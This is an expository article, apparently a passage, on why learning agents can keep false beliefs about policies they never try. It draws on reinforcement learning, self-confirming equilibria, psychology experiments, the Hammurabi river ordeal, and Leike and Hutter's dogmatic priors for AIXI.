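# Why an agent can hold false beliefs about what would have happened under other policies

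## The question: how an agent judges policies it does not follow

A counterfactual belief is a belief about what would have happened if something had gone differently. In decision theory and the theory of learning, the most important ones are about what an agent would have observed if it had acted differently, or if it had followed a different rule for choosing actions all along. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and receives something in return, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Any choice between options relies on such beliefs, because the agent takes only one option and has to estimate what the others would lead to.

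An agent's beliefs about policies it does not follow can stay false indefinitely, even if the agent reasons correctly from everything it observes. Game theorists found this problem in players who learn about each other over many rounds. It later appeared in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards. A related problem arises in a long philosophical dispute about actions that are also symptoms. The newest versions come from work on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about.

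### Actions, percepts and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines it in full. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1). In Leike's example, a robot acts by moving its motors or sending data over a network, it observes through cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

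A policy gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history, including histories that will never come up. An environment gives the probabilities of the next percept after every history and action. Together, a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ determine the probability of each history, and $\mu^\pi$ denotes that distribution.

The agent wants reward, so it ranks policies by their value, meaning expected reward with later rewards counting for less:

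$$V_\mu^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1} r_k\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives each later step less weight. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1.

An agent has a box with two buttons. Each press gives a reward of 1 or nothing, with a probability of reward of 0.6 for the left button and 0.8 for the right, and no press affects any other. The policy "always left" has a value of 0.6, "always right" has 0.8, and tossing a fair coin before each press has 0.7. A policy can also react to what happens. For example, "press left until it first gives nothing, then press right forever" has a value of about 0.76 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, because the agent switches to the right button after two or three presses on average.

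A history is on-path if it has positive probability under the policy the agent follows, and off-path otherwise. For an agent that always presses left, every history that includes a right press is off-path. The distinction applies to histories, not actions. An agent that follows the reactive policy eventually presses both buttons, but a history in which it gets nothing from the left button and presses left again is still off-path.

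### One stream of experience

An agent that knew the numbers 0.6 and 0.8 could compute the four values and pick the largest. Otherwise, it has to predict what would happen under each policy from its experience of only one.

Suppose the agent has pressed the left button a thousand times and collected about six hundred rewards. These presses test its prediction for the left button but provide no data on the right one. Its belief about the right button therefore depends on its prior (the beliefs it started with), either directly or through a link the prior assumes between the buttons. If the agent assumed at the start that both buttons give rewards at the same rate, it will now be nearly certain that the right button's rate is also about 0.6. That belief is wrong, even though the agent updated correctly at every step.

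The standard answer to how much an agent can rely on learning is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 in "Merging of opinions with increasing information". QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two people who start with different priors and watch the same data indefinitely. Their forecasts will converge if their priors are compatible, which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe as agreeing on which events are possible.

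To apply this to a learner, let one of the two "people" be the truth. Write $\xi$ for the learner's belief, a weighted average of all the environments it considers possible, and $\mu$ for the true environment. The usual sufficient condition is a grain of truth: the agent's prior gives positive weight to the process that in fact generates its history. Formally, there is some constant $c > 0$ such that $\xi^\pi(h) \geq c\,\mu^\pi(h)$ for every finite history $h$, and if $\mu$ is among the environments the learner considers, its prior weight can serve as $c$. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state the result in a form that fits agents:

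$$D_\infty(\xi^\pi, \mu^\pi \mid h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ with } \mu^\pi\text{-probability } 1$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $D_\infty$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the believed and true probabilities of any future event. If the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the histories that its own policy produces.

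In the simplest case, the true process is deterministic and the prior gives it a weight of 1/1024. Whenever the learner's best guess about the next symbol is wrong, it must have given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability cannot drop below 1/1024, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. The learner can therefore make at most ten wrong guesses.

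Blackwell and Dubins used a slightly weaker condition than a grain of truth, called absolute continuity. It requires that every event with positive probability in reality also has positive probability under the learner's belief, including events that depend on the infinite future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that shows why the condition must cover the infinite future. A coin lands heads with probability 2/3, but an observer is certain that the probability is 1/3. She gives every finite run of tosses positive probability, so no toss ever contradicts her belief. But she gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that will actually appear, and she never learns the true rate.

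*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) derives this result using an outside observer who watches the agent's actions and percepts as one long sequence and tries to predict the rest. The argument doesn't use the fact that the agent is acting, so the agent learns exactly as much as a well-informed observer would from watching the same sequence.

Because all values lie between 0 and 1, the error in the agent's estimate of its own policy's value is at most the total variation distance, so the error goes to zero as that distance does. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence.

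### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem holds for any policy, but only along the histories that policy generates, so it does not guarantee convergence for every policy an agent might compare. For example, convergence for "always right" requires an agent that presses right. Leike (2016) states in *Exploration Potential* that an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows while its model of the environment stays wrong, and that it may never learn the value of the best policy.

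The agent that assumed a single payout rate for both buttons gives the true environment no weight in its prior, because that assumption is false. But as long as the agent presses only left, a world where both buttons have a payout rate of 0.6 generates the same histories as the real one. If the prior gives that world some weight, the grain-of-truth condition holds for the process the agent is in. In the long run, every prediction the agent gets to check is correct, but its belief about the other button stays false.

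Whether the error does harm depends on the comparison it feeds. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows and $\tilde\pi$ an alternative. If

$$V_\xi^{\tilde\pi} < V_\xi^{\pi} \quad\text{while}\quad V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} > V_\mu^{\pi},$$

the agent thinks the alternative worse when it is in fact better. It has no reason to switch, and without switching it may never collect the evidence that would change its mind. The obvious remedy is exploration, which means taking actions that do not look best at present in order to learn their results. An agent that keeps trying every action in every kind of situation turns all of them into on-path experience. That costs reward, and in some environments a single trial can do permanent damage.

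The same gap appears in games. Miller and Sanchirico recount that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the merging theorem in 1993 to conclude that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about the future course of play. But two players can still disagree indefinitely about how a rival would respond to a move that nobody makes.

### Three readings of "what would have happened"

In the two-button box, it is clear what a true counterfactual belief would be. The environment is a function from histories and actions to percepts, so we can put in the other action and find that the right button would have given a reward with probability 0.8. This is no longer clear when something in the world influences both the action and its result. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with an invented parasite that makes its hosts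 fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and does not cause the infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. It is unclear whether a belief about what would happen if the agent petted the kitten should take this higher probability into account.

One reading is conditioning: treat the action as evidence, and use the probability of outcomes given the action. With $s$ for the hidden state (infected or not), $a$ for the action and $e$ for the percept,

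$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a).$$

Another is intervention: set the action from outside, as if a hand reached in and moved the agent's arm, and leave the beliefs about its causes alone. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the notation is $\mathrm{do}(a)$:

$$P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor, but that difference can reverse a decision. Suppose half of all people carry the parasite, carriers pet kittens 80% of the time and non-carriers 20% of the time, and petting adds 1 to utility while infection subtracts 10.

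| | Chance of infection if the agent pets | Expected utility of petting | Chance of infection if it declines | Expected utility of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.8 | −7 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Intervention | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | −5 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory maximises expected utility conditional on its action, so it leaves the kitten alone. An agent that follows causal decision theory maximises expected utility under intervention, so it pets the kitten.

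Everitt and colleagues side with the causal agent here but with the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in this literature. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. The evidential agent takes only the closed box and ends up richer than the causal agent, which takes both. Researchers still dispute which reading gives the correct counterfactual, and their disagreement is sharpest when two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma.

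The remaining reading replaces the whole policy. The question is then what would have happened if a different rule had governed every response, including responses to situations that never arise. Everitt and colleagues describe the contrast as between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am", and they extend the kitten story to show that it matters. In the extended version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may meet a kitten only later. An evidential agent that conditions on its entire policy notices at the start that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An evidential agent that conditions only on its next action does not yet have that evidence, so it pays for the visit.

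This particular difference disappears under intervention, because fixing future actions from outside provides no evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in their model, intervening on the whole policy and intervening on the next action give the same prediction for the next percept.

All of these readings agree in the two-button box, because no hidden factor affects both the press and the payout. They differ when the agent's choice carries information about the rest of the world, as it ordinarily does when the agent is part of that world.

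### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can keep in mind every game he might be playing. Since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself.

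Alexei is a dualistic agent, meaning he is outside his environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The definitions and the two-button box described above also involve dualistic agents. This description is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go.

Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to improve. No sharp line separates her from her environment. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can reason about herself and even alter herself, and other things in the world can model her too.

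Alexei's question "what if I pressed the other button?" has an answer even if he never finds it out, because the game is a function with an output for each button. Emmy will take only one action, and it is a fact about her world, produced by the same laws and circumstances as everything around her. If she knows enough about them to foresee that she will go left, then "Emmy goes right" describes something that does not happen in the world as she understands it, and it is hard to say what should follow from it.

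A designer who writes down a decision problem leaves a gap in it for the agent. She can run the problem with one program in the gap, run it again with another, and compare the rewards. This is literal policy replacement, and it gives her a fact to check beliefs against. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she has by then already divided the world into the agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". The agent in the gap has only one run and one history. It can see what followed from its own choices, but how its choices map to outcomes, in their words, "isn't an observable fact" for it, so it has to construct that map.

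Even if correct counterfactuals are an artefact of how people set up decision problems, and an agent is free to invent its own, Demski and Garrabrant find that most of the question remains open. Intelligent agents do something when they decide, and it often works, so a theory should be able to describe it. If any counterfactuals were acceptable, it would also be hard to explain what is wrong with an agent that reliably picks the smaller of two piles of money because it expects disaster from the larger.

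### Self-models

An embedded agent that predicts its world will also predict its own actions. In the theory of embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues develop, each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's overall belief $\rho$ therefore includes two kinds of prediction. The self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, gives the probability that the agent will take action $a$ after history $h$, and $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ gives the probability that it will then receive percept $e$.

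A self-model in this sense predicts the agent's behaviour but need not represent how the agent arrives at it. An agent cannot contain a complete replica of itself because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, the replica would have to be as big as the agent. Even a self-model that only predicts behaviour makes a grain of truth harder to secure, because the process the agent must have in its prior now includes its own decisions, which depend on that prior.

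To evaluate a policy $\pi$ that it does not follow, such an agent can strike out the self-model and write $\pi$ in its place, keeping its predictions of percepts as they are:

$$\rho^\pi(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\rho(e_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)$$

This imitates the designer's swap, but every factor on the right except $\pi$ is the agent's own belief, including its beliefs about what follows actions it has never taken. If the agent is certain that it will not press the right button, it has no belief about what would follow, because the probability of any result given a right press is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", a positive probability for every history, and note that a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to supply it. The agent's prediction about a button it never presses may rest entirely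 on such a hypothesis.

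## The untried machine and the river ordeal: false beliefs that experience never tests

An agent that reasons well weighs what it expects to lose by exploring against what it expects to learn. Sometimes it concludes that an action is not worth trying. It then keeps its initial belief about that action, and it can justify its choice at every step. An example with two slot machines shows how this happens.

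### The untried machine

A gambler knows that the first machine pays 0.5 every round. The second machine is either good and always pays 1, or bad and always pays 0. She thinks it is good with probability $p$, and she can find out which it is with one pull.

If she pulls it and it is good, she gets 1 in this round and in every later one. If it is bad, she gets nothing in this round and then returns to the safe machine, which is worth $\gamma/2$ because its payments start a round late. With values normalised as before, so that 0.5 in every round has a value of 0.5, trying the second machine is worth

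$$V_{\text{try}} = p + (1-p)\,\frac{\gamma}{2}, \qquad\text{which exceeds } \tfrac12 \text{ only if}\qquad p > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is about 0.09. A gambler with $p = 0.05$ calculates that trying the other machine is worth 0.4775, so she stays with the safe one. Its payouts contain no information about the other machine, so her belief doesn't change and she makes the same choice every round. If the other machine is good, she earns half of what she could have for as long as she plays.

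Her reasoning is hard to fault. If 5% is an accurate estimate for machines of this sort, nineteen out of twenty gamblers in her position are right to stay away, and the twentieth remains 95% confident of something false. Her prior gives the truth some probability, unlike the prior of the agent with the two buttons. But this grain of truth guarantees only that she will predict the safe machine correctly, which she does.

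### What a pull is worth beyond its payout

The gain from trying splits into two parts:

$$V_{\text{try}} - \tfrac12 = \gamma\cdot\frac{p}{2} \;-\; (1-\gamma)\left(\tfrac12 - p\right).$$

The first term is the value of information. With probability $p$ the pull reveals a good machine, and the gambler then earns an extra 0.5 in every later round. The second term is the payoff she expects to give up in the current round. With $p = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the information is worth 0.09 and she gives up 0.03, so she pulls, although a single pull pays much less on average than the safe machine. With $p = 0.05$, the information is worth only 0.0225 and she would give up 0.045, so she does not pull.

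More patient gamblers put more weight on what they might learn. Someone who cares only about the current round needs $p$ to be above 0.5 to try the machine, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 0.01 is enough. But the threshold stays above zero for every $\gamma$ below 1, so however patient the gambler is, some pessimistic prior will stop her from trying it. The calculation also assumes that a bad pull wastes only one round. If she thought that a single pull might ruin her forever, patience could make her more cautious. Priors of this kind can stop even AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment, from exploring.

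One try is not enough to judge most options. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) simulated an agent that chooses between a status quo with a known payoff of 0 and a new option that pays either 1 or −1 with unknown odds. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and experiments exactly as much as its patience justifies. They measured the share of time it spends on the better option, giving later rounds less weight.

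| Average payoff of the new option, as the agent first believes | True average payoff | $\gamma$ | Share of discounted time on the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.506 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

In the first three rows the agent is too pessimistic about the new option. It either never tries the option or tries it and usually does well, although a few early losses can make it return to the status quo permanently. In the last three rows the agent is too optimistic, so it tries the new option, loses repeatedly and eventually gives up. Optimism can still hurt a patient agent more than pessimism (0.392 against 0.506), because the agent has to use the worse option to learn about it, but an optimistic agent does eventually discover its mistake. Fudenberg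 and Levine apply this to economic policy. A government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief will see it fail, but a government that rejects a good policy gets no data about it.

A lot of data does not necessarily help either. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) describes an urn with 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. A player knows that there are 90 balls but not how many of each colour. She bets on a colour before every draw and then learns only whether she won. Suppose she keeps betting on green. In the long run she wins 7 times in 18 and becomes certain that there are 35 green balls. She may then reasonably think that the other 55 are about evenly split, say 28 black and 27 yellow, which would make green the best bet. But black would win half the time. If she tried black early on and was unlucky,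 her own experience seems to support this false belief. Patience might make her experiment for longer at the start, but the value of further experiments goes to zero as her beliefs settle.

### Beekeepers who stopped looking

Jerker Denrell and James March described a human version of this problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect. After a bad experience, people avoid the thing that caused it, so they never discover that the experience was unusual. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of a weekly lecture series. Someone who hears a dull talk in a good series may never go back, while someone who hears a brilliant talk in a dull series will go back and soon find out what it is usually like.

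Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. They suspected that it would be stronger when people have to work out which features of an option matter, and tested this online with 101 participants who played beekeepers. Each hive held one of sixteen varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. Two of these features mattered, and one combination of them meant that the bees were dangerous, so a quarter of the varieties would sting. Harvesting a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. Participants made 64 visits and saw every variety four times. One group always found out afterwards whether the bees were dangerous, even if they had avoided the hive, while the other group found out only by harvesting.

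Both groups then took a surprise test without feedback. The group that had always received feedback chose correctly on 81.5% of trials, and the other group on 71.5%. Rich and Gureckis also asked what percentage of hives were dangerous. The true figure was 25%, and the average answer was 28.2% in the first group and 35.8% in the second. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.017), while the difference in estimates just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055).

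Suppose that only striped bees with antennae are dangerous. A participant who gets stung a few times notices the stripes and stops paying attention to antennae. To this participant, striped bees sting about half the time, and harvesting them at these prices loses an average of 4 cents per visit. Avoiding all striped bees therefore makes sense, but it keeps the participant from discovering that those without antennae are harmless. The test choices fit this explanation. The better-fitting rule based on a single relevant feature matched 83% of choices among participants who had learned only from their own harvests, compared with 74% in the other group.

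Those participants also had less feedback overall, which could by itself make people less accurate. Rich and Gureckis checked this with a computer model of how people learn categories. When the model got feedback only on hives it approached, it kept avoiding some good ones. When it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives, the bias disappeared, so in the simulations the bias came from which feedback was missing rather than from how little there was. The effect on earnings is less clear. The better-informed participants did not score significantly more points in the test, partly because a few of them harvested almost everything.

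*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) later used the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In its experiments, people fell into this particular trap even with interventions that should have helped. Children may be less susceptible. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better.

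Avoiding losses seems to make such beliefs more durable. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, gave participants two bags that contained the same mix of coloured balls. In the first sixteen draws, participants saw twelve balls from one bag and four from the other, which tends to make people think the bags differ. After that they chose freely. The false impression lasted when each draw brought either a loss or nothing, but not when it brought either a gain or nothing. In earlier experiments by Harris and colleagues, where draws could bring gains or losses, it faded when gains were rare but lasted when they were frequent, because people who are already doing well have little reason to look elsewhere.

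### Equilibria that rest on untested beliefs

In a game, the untried option is often a move whose result depends on how other players would respond. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave the standard definition of a situation in which mistakes about these responses can last. A set of policies, one for each player, is a self-confirming equilibrium if every player has beliefs about the others such that

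- the player's policy is a best response to those beliefs, and
- the beliefs are correct about everything the others do on-path.

The more familiar Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about situations that never arise in play. The gambler who stays with the safe machine is in a one-player self-confirming equilibrium, where chance, rather than an opponent, determines the outcomes of her choices.

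Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer reached a similar idea by studying infinitely repeated games. *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1991) defines a subjective equilibrium as one where each player's policy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to the play that actually results. The merging theorem leads to such an equilibrium, in which new observations can only strengthen the beliefs.

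Kalai and Lehrer also proved that if players observe each other's actions, play in a subjective equilibrium is approximately the play of some Nash equilibrium. An example with two shopkeepers shows why. Ann keeps her price high because she believes that Bob would respond to any cut with a permanent price war. In fact Bob would do nothing, and a cut would raise her profit. Suppose we replace Bob with someone who really would start the price war. Since Ann never cuts her price, the new Bob behaves exactly like the real one and earns the same, so his threat costs him nothing. Ann's belief is now true, and her high price was already the best response to it. If we also replace Ann with someone who would do whatever Bob expects of her, we get a Nash equilibrium with the same prices in every week.

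The equivalence covers only what an outsider would observe. The real Ann still has a false belief and loses money because of it. Fudenberg and Levine make a similar point with a simplified model of tax policy. A government chooses high or low redistribution, then a citizen decides whether to invest. Under low redistribution the citizen would invest and the government's payoff would be 2. But the government believes that nobody would invest under either policy, which would make low redistribution worth only 1, so it chooses high redistribution and gets 1.5. A Nash equilibrium can produce the same outcome, but only if the citizen would refuse a profitable investment under low redistribution. Fudenberg and Levine find no good reason for anyone to do that, whereas a government's mistaken belief about a policy it hasn't tried is easy to understand.

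With three players the equivalence can fail if one of them cannot tell who deviated. Bonanno's *Rational play in games* (2021) discusses an example from the 1993 paper. Players 1 and 2 each get 1 if both of them continue. If either drops out, player 3 has to choose left or right without knowing which of them it was. Dropping out gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 3 chooses right and 0 if player 3 chooses left. For player 2 the payoffs are reversed. Both continue if player 1 expects left and player 2 expects right. Keeping player 1 in the game requires a probability of left of at least 2/3, while keeping player 2 in requires at most 1/3, so no single policy for player 3 can make both beliefs true.

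The equivalence also depends on players knowing their own payoffs. *Subjective games and equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1995) drops this assumption and lets players rely on their own assessments of the game, with slot machines among its examples. Players who optimise repeatedly still converge to a subjective equilibrium, but its play need not match any Nash equilibrium of the true game. For a single gambler, a Nash equilibrium is the best policy for the machines as they are, which means playing the second machine if it is good. We could make Ann's belief true by imagining a different Bob, because his response to a price cut was never part of the rules. But the second machine's payout is part of the rules, so changing it would change the game.

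Bargaining experiments suggest that players lose a lot of money by not knowing how others would respond to actions they haven't tried. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine separate the losses that players could recognise using what they already know from those they could discover only by trying something else. Proposers lost three to five times as much in the second way as responders knowingly gave up by refusing low offers. These experiments last only about ten rounds, though, so they cannot show that proposers would remain this ignorant with more experience.

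### The river ordeal

Under the second law in the Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, a person accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he drowned, the accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The procedure seems to assume that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones. Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) asks why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure. If people could believe that about the river, the authorities might as well have taught them that lightning strikes criminals, and saved the cost of witnesses and judges.

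The answer depends on how many unusual actions it takes to test the belief. In the paper's model, a suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness either accuses him truthfully or accuses an innocent person, and the accused goes into the river. Suppose that half of all people drown regardless of guilt, that drowning or execution costs 10, that the crime is worth 3 to the suspect, and that a false accusation is worth 2 to the witness. If witnesses are truthful, a crime brings the suspect $3 - 5 = -2$ on average, so he is better off obeying the law. The witness believes that innocent people never drown, and compares two options:

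| The witness's choice | Payoff the witness expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the guilty person | −5 | −5 |
| Accuse an innocent person | −8 | −3 |

The false belief keeps the witness honest, and honest witnesses deter crime. If witnesses knew the truth, they would lie and crime would pay.

Fudenberg and Levine model these choices in a population where people live long lives, meet at random and care a lot about the future. Newcomers grow up believing the local superstition but are not completely certain of it, and they experiment whenever they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by getting it. The lightning belief cannot last among such people, because a young person can test it by committing several crimes, which is enough to show that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else.

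Young people in the river society commit a few crimes too. Truthful witnesses accuse them, many drown, and the rest conclude that crime is not worth the risk, which is true as long as witnesses are honest. The false belief is about what happens after a false accusation, and only a witness to a crime can test that. Witnesses are rare because most people have learned to obey the law, so anyone who made a false accusation as an experiment would probably wait a very long time for a chance to use the result.

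In the slot machine example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a gambler with $p = 0.2$ tries the second machine if she can play every round. If she can play now but in only one out of ten later rounds, a pull still costs 0.03, but the value of the information falls from 0.09 to 0.009, so she doesn't try the second machine. With these numbers, a pull is worthwhile only if she gets a turn in more than a third of later rounds.

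In general, Fudenberg and Levine show that patient learners will correct false beliefs about what follows a single deviation from normal play, but false beliefs about what follows two or more deviations can survive. They prove this survival for games where everyone sees all earlier moves and nobody moves twice, under some further technical conditions. They prove only that some priors let these beliefs survive, so the result doesn't imply that every society with a river ordeal would keep believing in it.

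The same thing can happen without superstition about nature. In another of their examples, three players take turns and each can stop or pass. Whoever stops gets 1 and the others get nothing, but if all three pass, each gets 2. Player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would stop, and so plans to stop first. Player 1 correctly expects this and stops immediately. Player 1 can experiment by passing, but will only confirm that player 2 stops. Player 2 rarely gets a turn to test the false belief about player 3.

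The river is needed to deter lies. *Superstition and Rational Learning* also considers a version where the authorities punish whomever the witness names and never punish the witness. The witness then knows the result of a lie without trying one, and so lies. With the river, the result of a lie depends on a fact about drowning that people could learn only from experience.

One objection is that people who die in the river cannot pass on what they learned. Fudenberg and Levine reply that the belief would collapse because of false accusers who get away with lying, and those people survive. Their account has more trouble with crimes where the accuser controls the opportunity, such as a man who murders his wife and blames a stranger, because he can test a lie without waiting for a crime to occur. The result is also weaker if crimes happen for other reasons at a fixed rate, because sufficiently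 patient witnesses will eventually find it worthwhile to test a false accusation, and the superstition will collapse. But for any level of patience, the belief survives if the crime rate is low enough, and most people today are never called as a witness.

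## AIXI and the fear of deviating: how a prior can lock in any policy

The belief about the river survives because hardly anyone gets a useful chance to test it. A false belief can also survive when the agent could test it at any moment but believes that doing so would be disastrous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment and plans with unlimited computing power, so neither too few hypotheses nor poor planning can explain the failure.

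### Every computable environment at once

AIXI's belief is a weighted sum of all computable environments, and its policy is the best one according to that belief:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad \pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_\xi^\pi$$

The first formula gives the probability of receiving the percepts $e_{1:t}$ if the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$. It is a weighted sum of the predictions of each environment $\nu$. An environment's initial weight halves with each extra bit of $K(\nu)$, the length of the shortest program that simulates it, so a simple environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

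The second formula describes how AIXI plans. AIXI considers every possible future, averages over the percepts it might receive, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could do this exactly, so AIXI is a theoretical standard.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights. In any particular environment, another agent may do better.

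The weights depend on program length, which depends in turn on the programming language or, in the theory, on the universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little. If another language cuts the weight of the true process to a hundredth of its value, the limit on wrong guesses in the earlier example rises only from ten to sixteen. Leike and Hutter show that the choice can have a large effect on an agent that chooses actions.

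### A prior that punishes deviation

Take any policy $\pi$ that a computer program could carry out, such as "always press left". Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment $\nu_\pi$ that produces percepts exactly as the mixture $\xi$ does for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent deviates, every reward is zero forever. They then mix this environment with the original belief. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the new belief is

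$$\xi' = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi .$$

This prior is still universal, because it gives every computable environment positive weight. The true environment is among them, so the prior contains a grain of truth.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and $\xi$ still values $\pi$ at more than $\varepsilon$.

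Suppose that the policy earns 0.3 and that $\varepsilon$ is 1/99, which gives the punishing environment a weight of 0.99.

| | Punishing environment (weight 0.99) | Original mixture (weight 0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following the policy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

Deviating looks at least thirty times worse than carrying on, even if the agent assumes that without punishment it would earn the maximum reward forever.

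Experience cannot change these weights. After a history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$, the weight of the punishing environment is

$$\frac{0.99\,\nu_\pi(h)}{0.99\,\nu_\pi(h) + 0.01\,\xi(h)} = 0.99, \qquad\text{because } \nu_\pi(h) = \xi(h).$$

Within each part of its belief, the agent still shifts weight towards environments that predict its percepts well, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. But the two parts fit the data equally well at every step, so the agent remains 99% sure that deviating leads to ruin.

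AIXI takes the value of information into account. A single positive reward after a deviation would refute the punishing environment, and AIXI's calculation includes everything it could earn afterwards. Patience helped the gambler with two slot machines, but it doesn't help here, because a punished deviation also loses the reward from every later round. If the policy earns 0.3, the agent will deviate only if it assigns at least a 30% chance to there being no punishment, whatever its discount factor.

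Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. It makes the agent so sure that deviating from its current policy would be disastrous that the agent never tests this belief. The agent gives up the policy only when it expects almost no reward from it and so has little to lose. In their example, a task gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior averages 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2. They note that an AIXI that cares only about the next reward does succeed at this task, because it ignores later consequences.

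These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is optimal. Researchers have used average reward under a universal prior as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another universal prior. They also prove that every computable policy, including one that does nothing, gets a nearly perfect score under some universal prior.

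### Any set of policies can be an equilibrium

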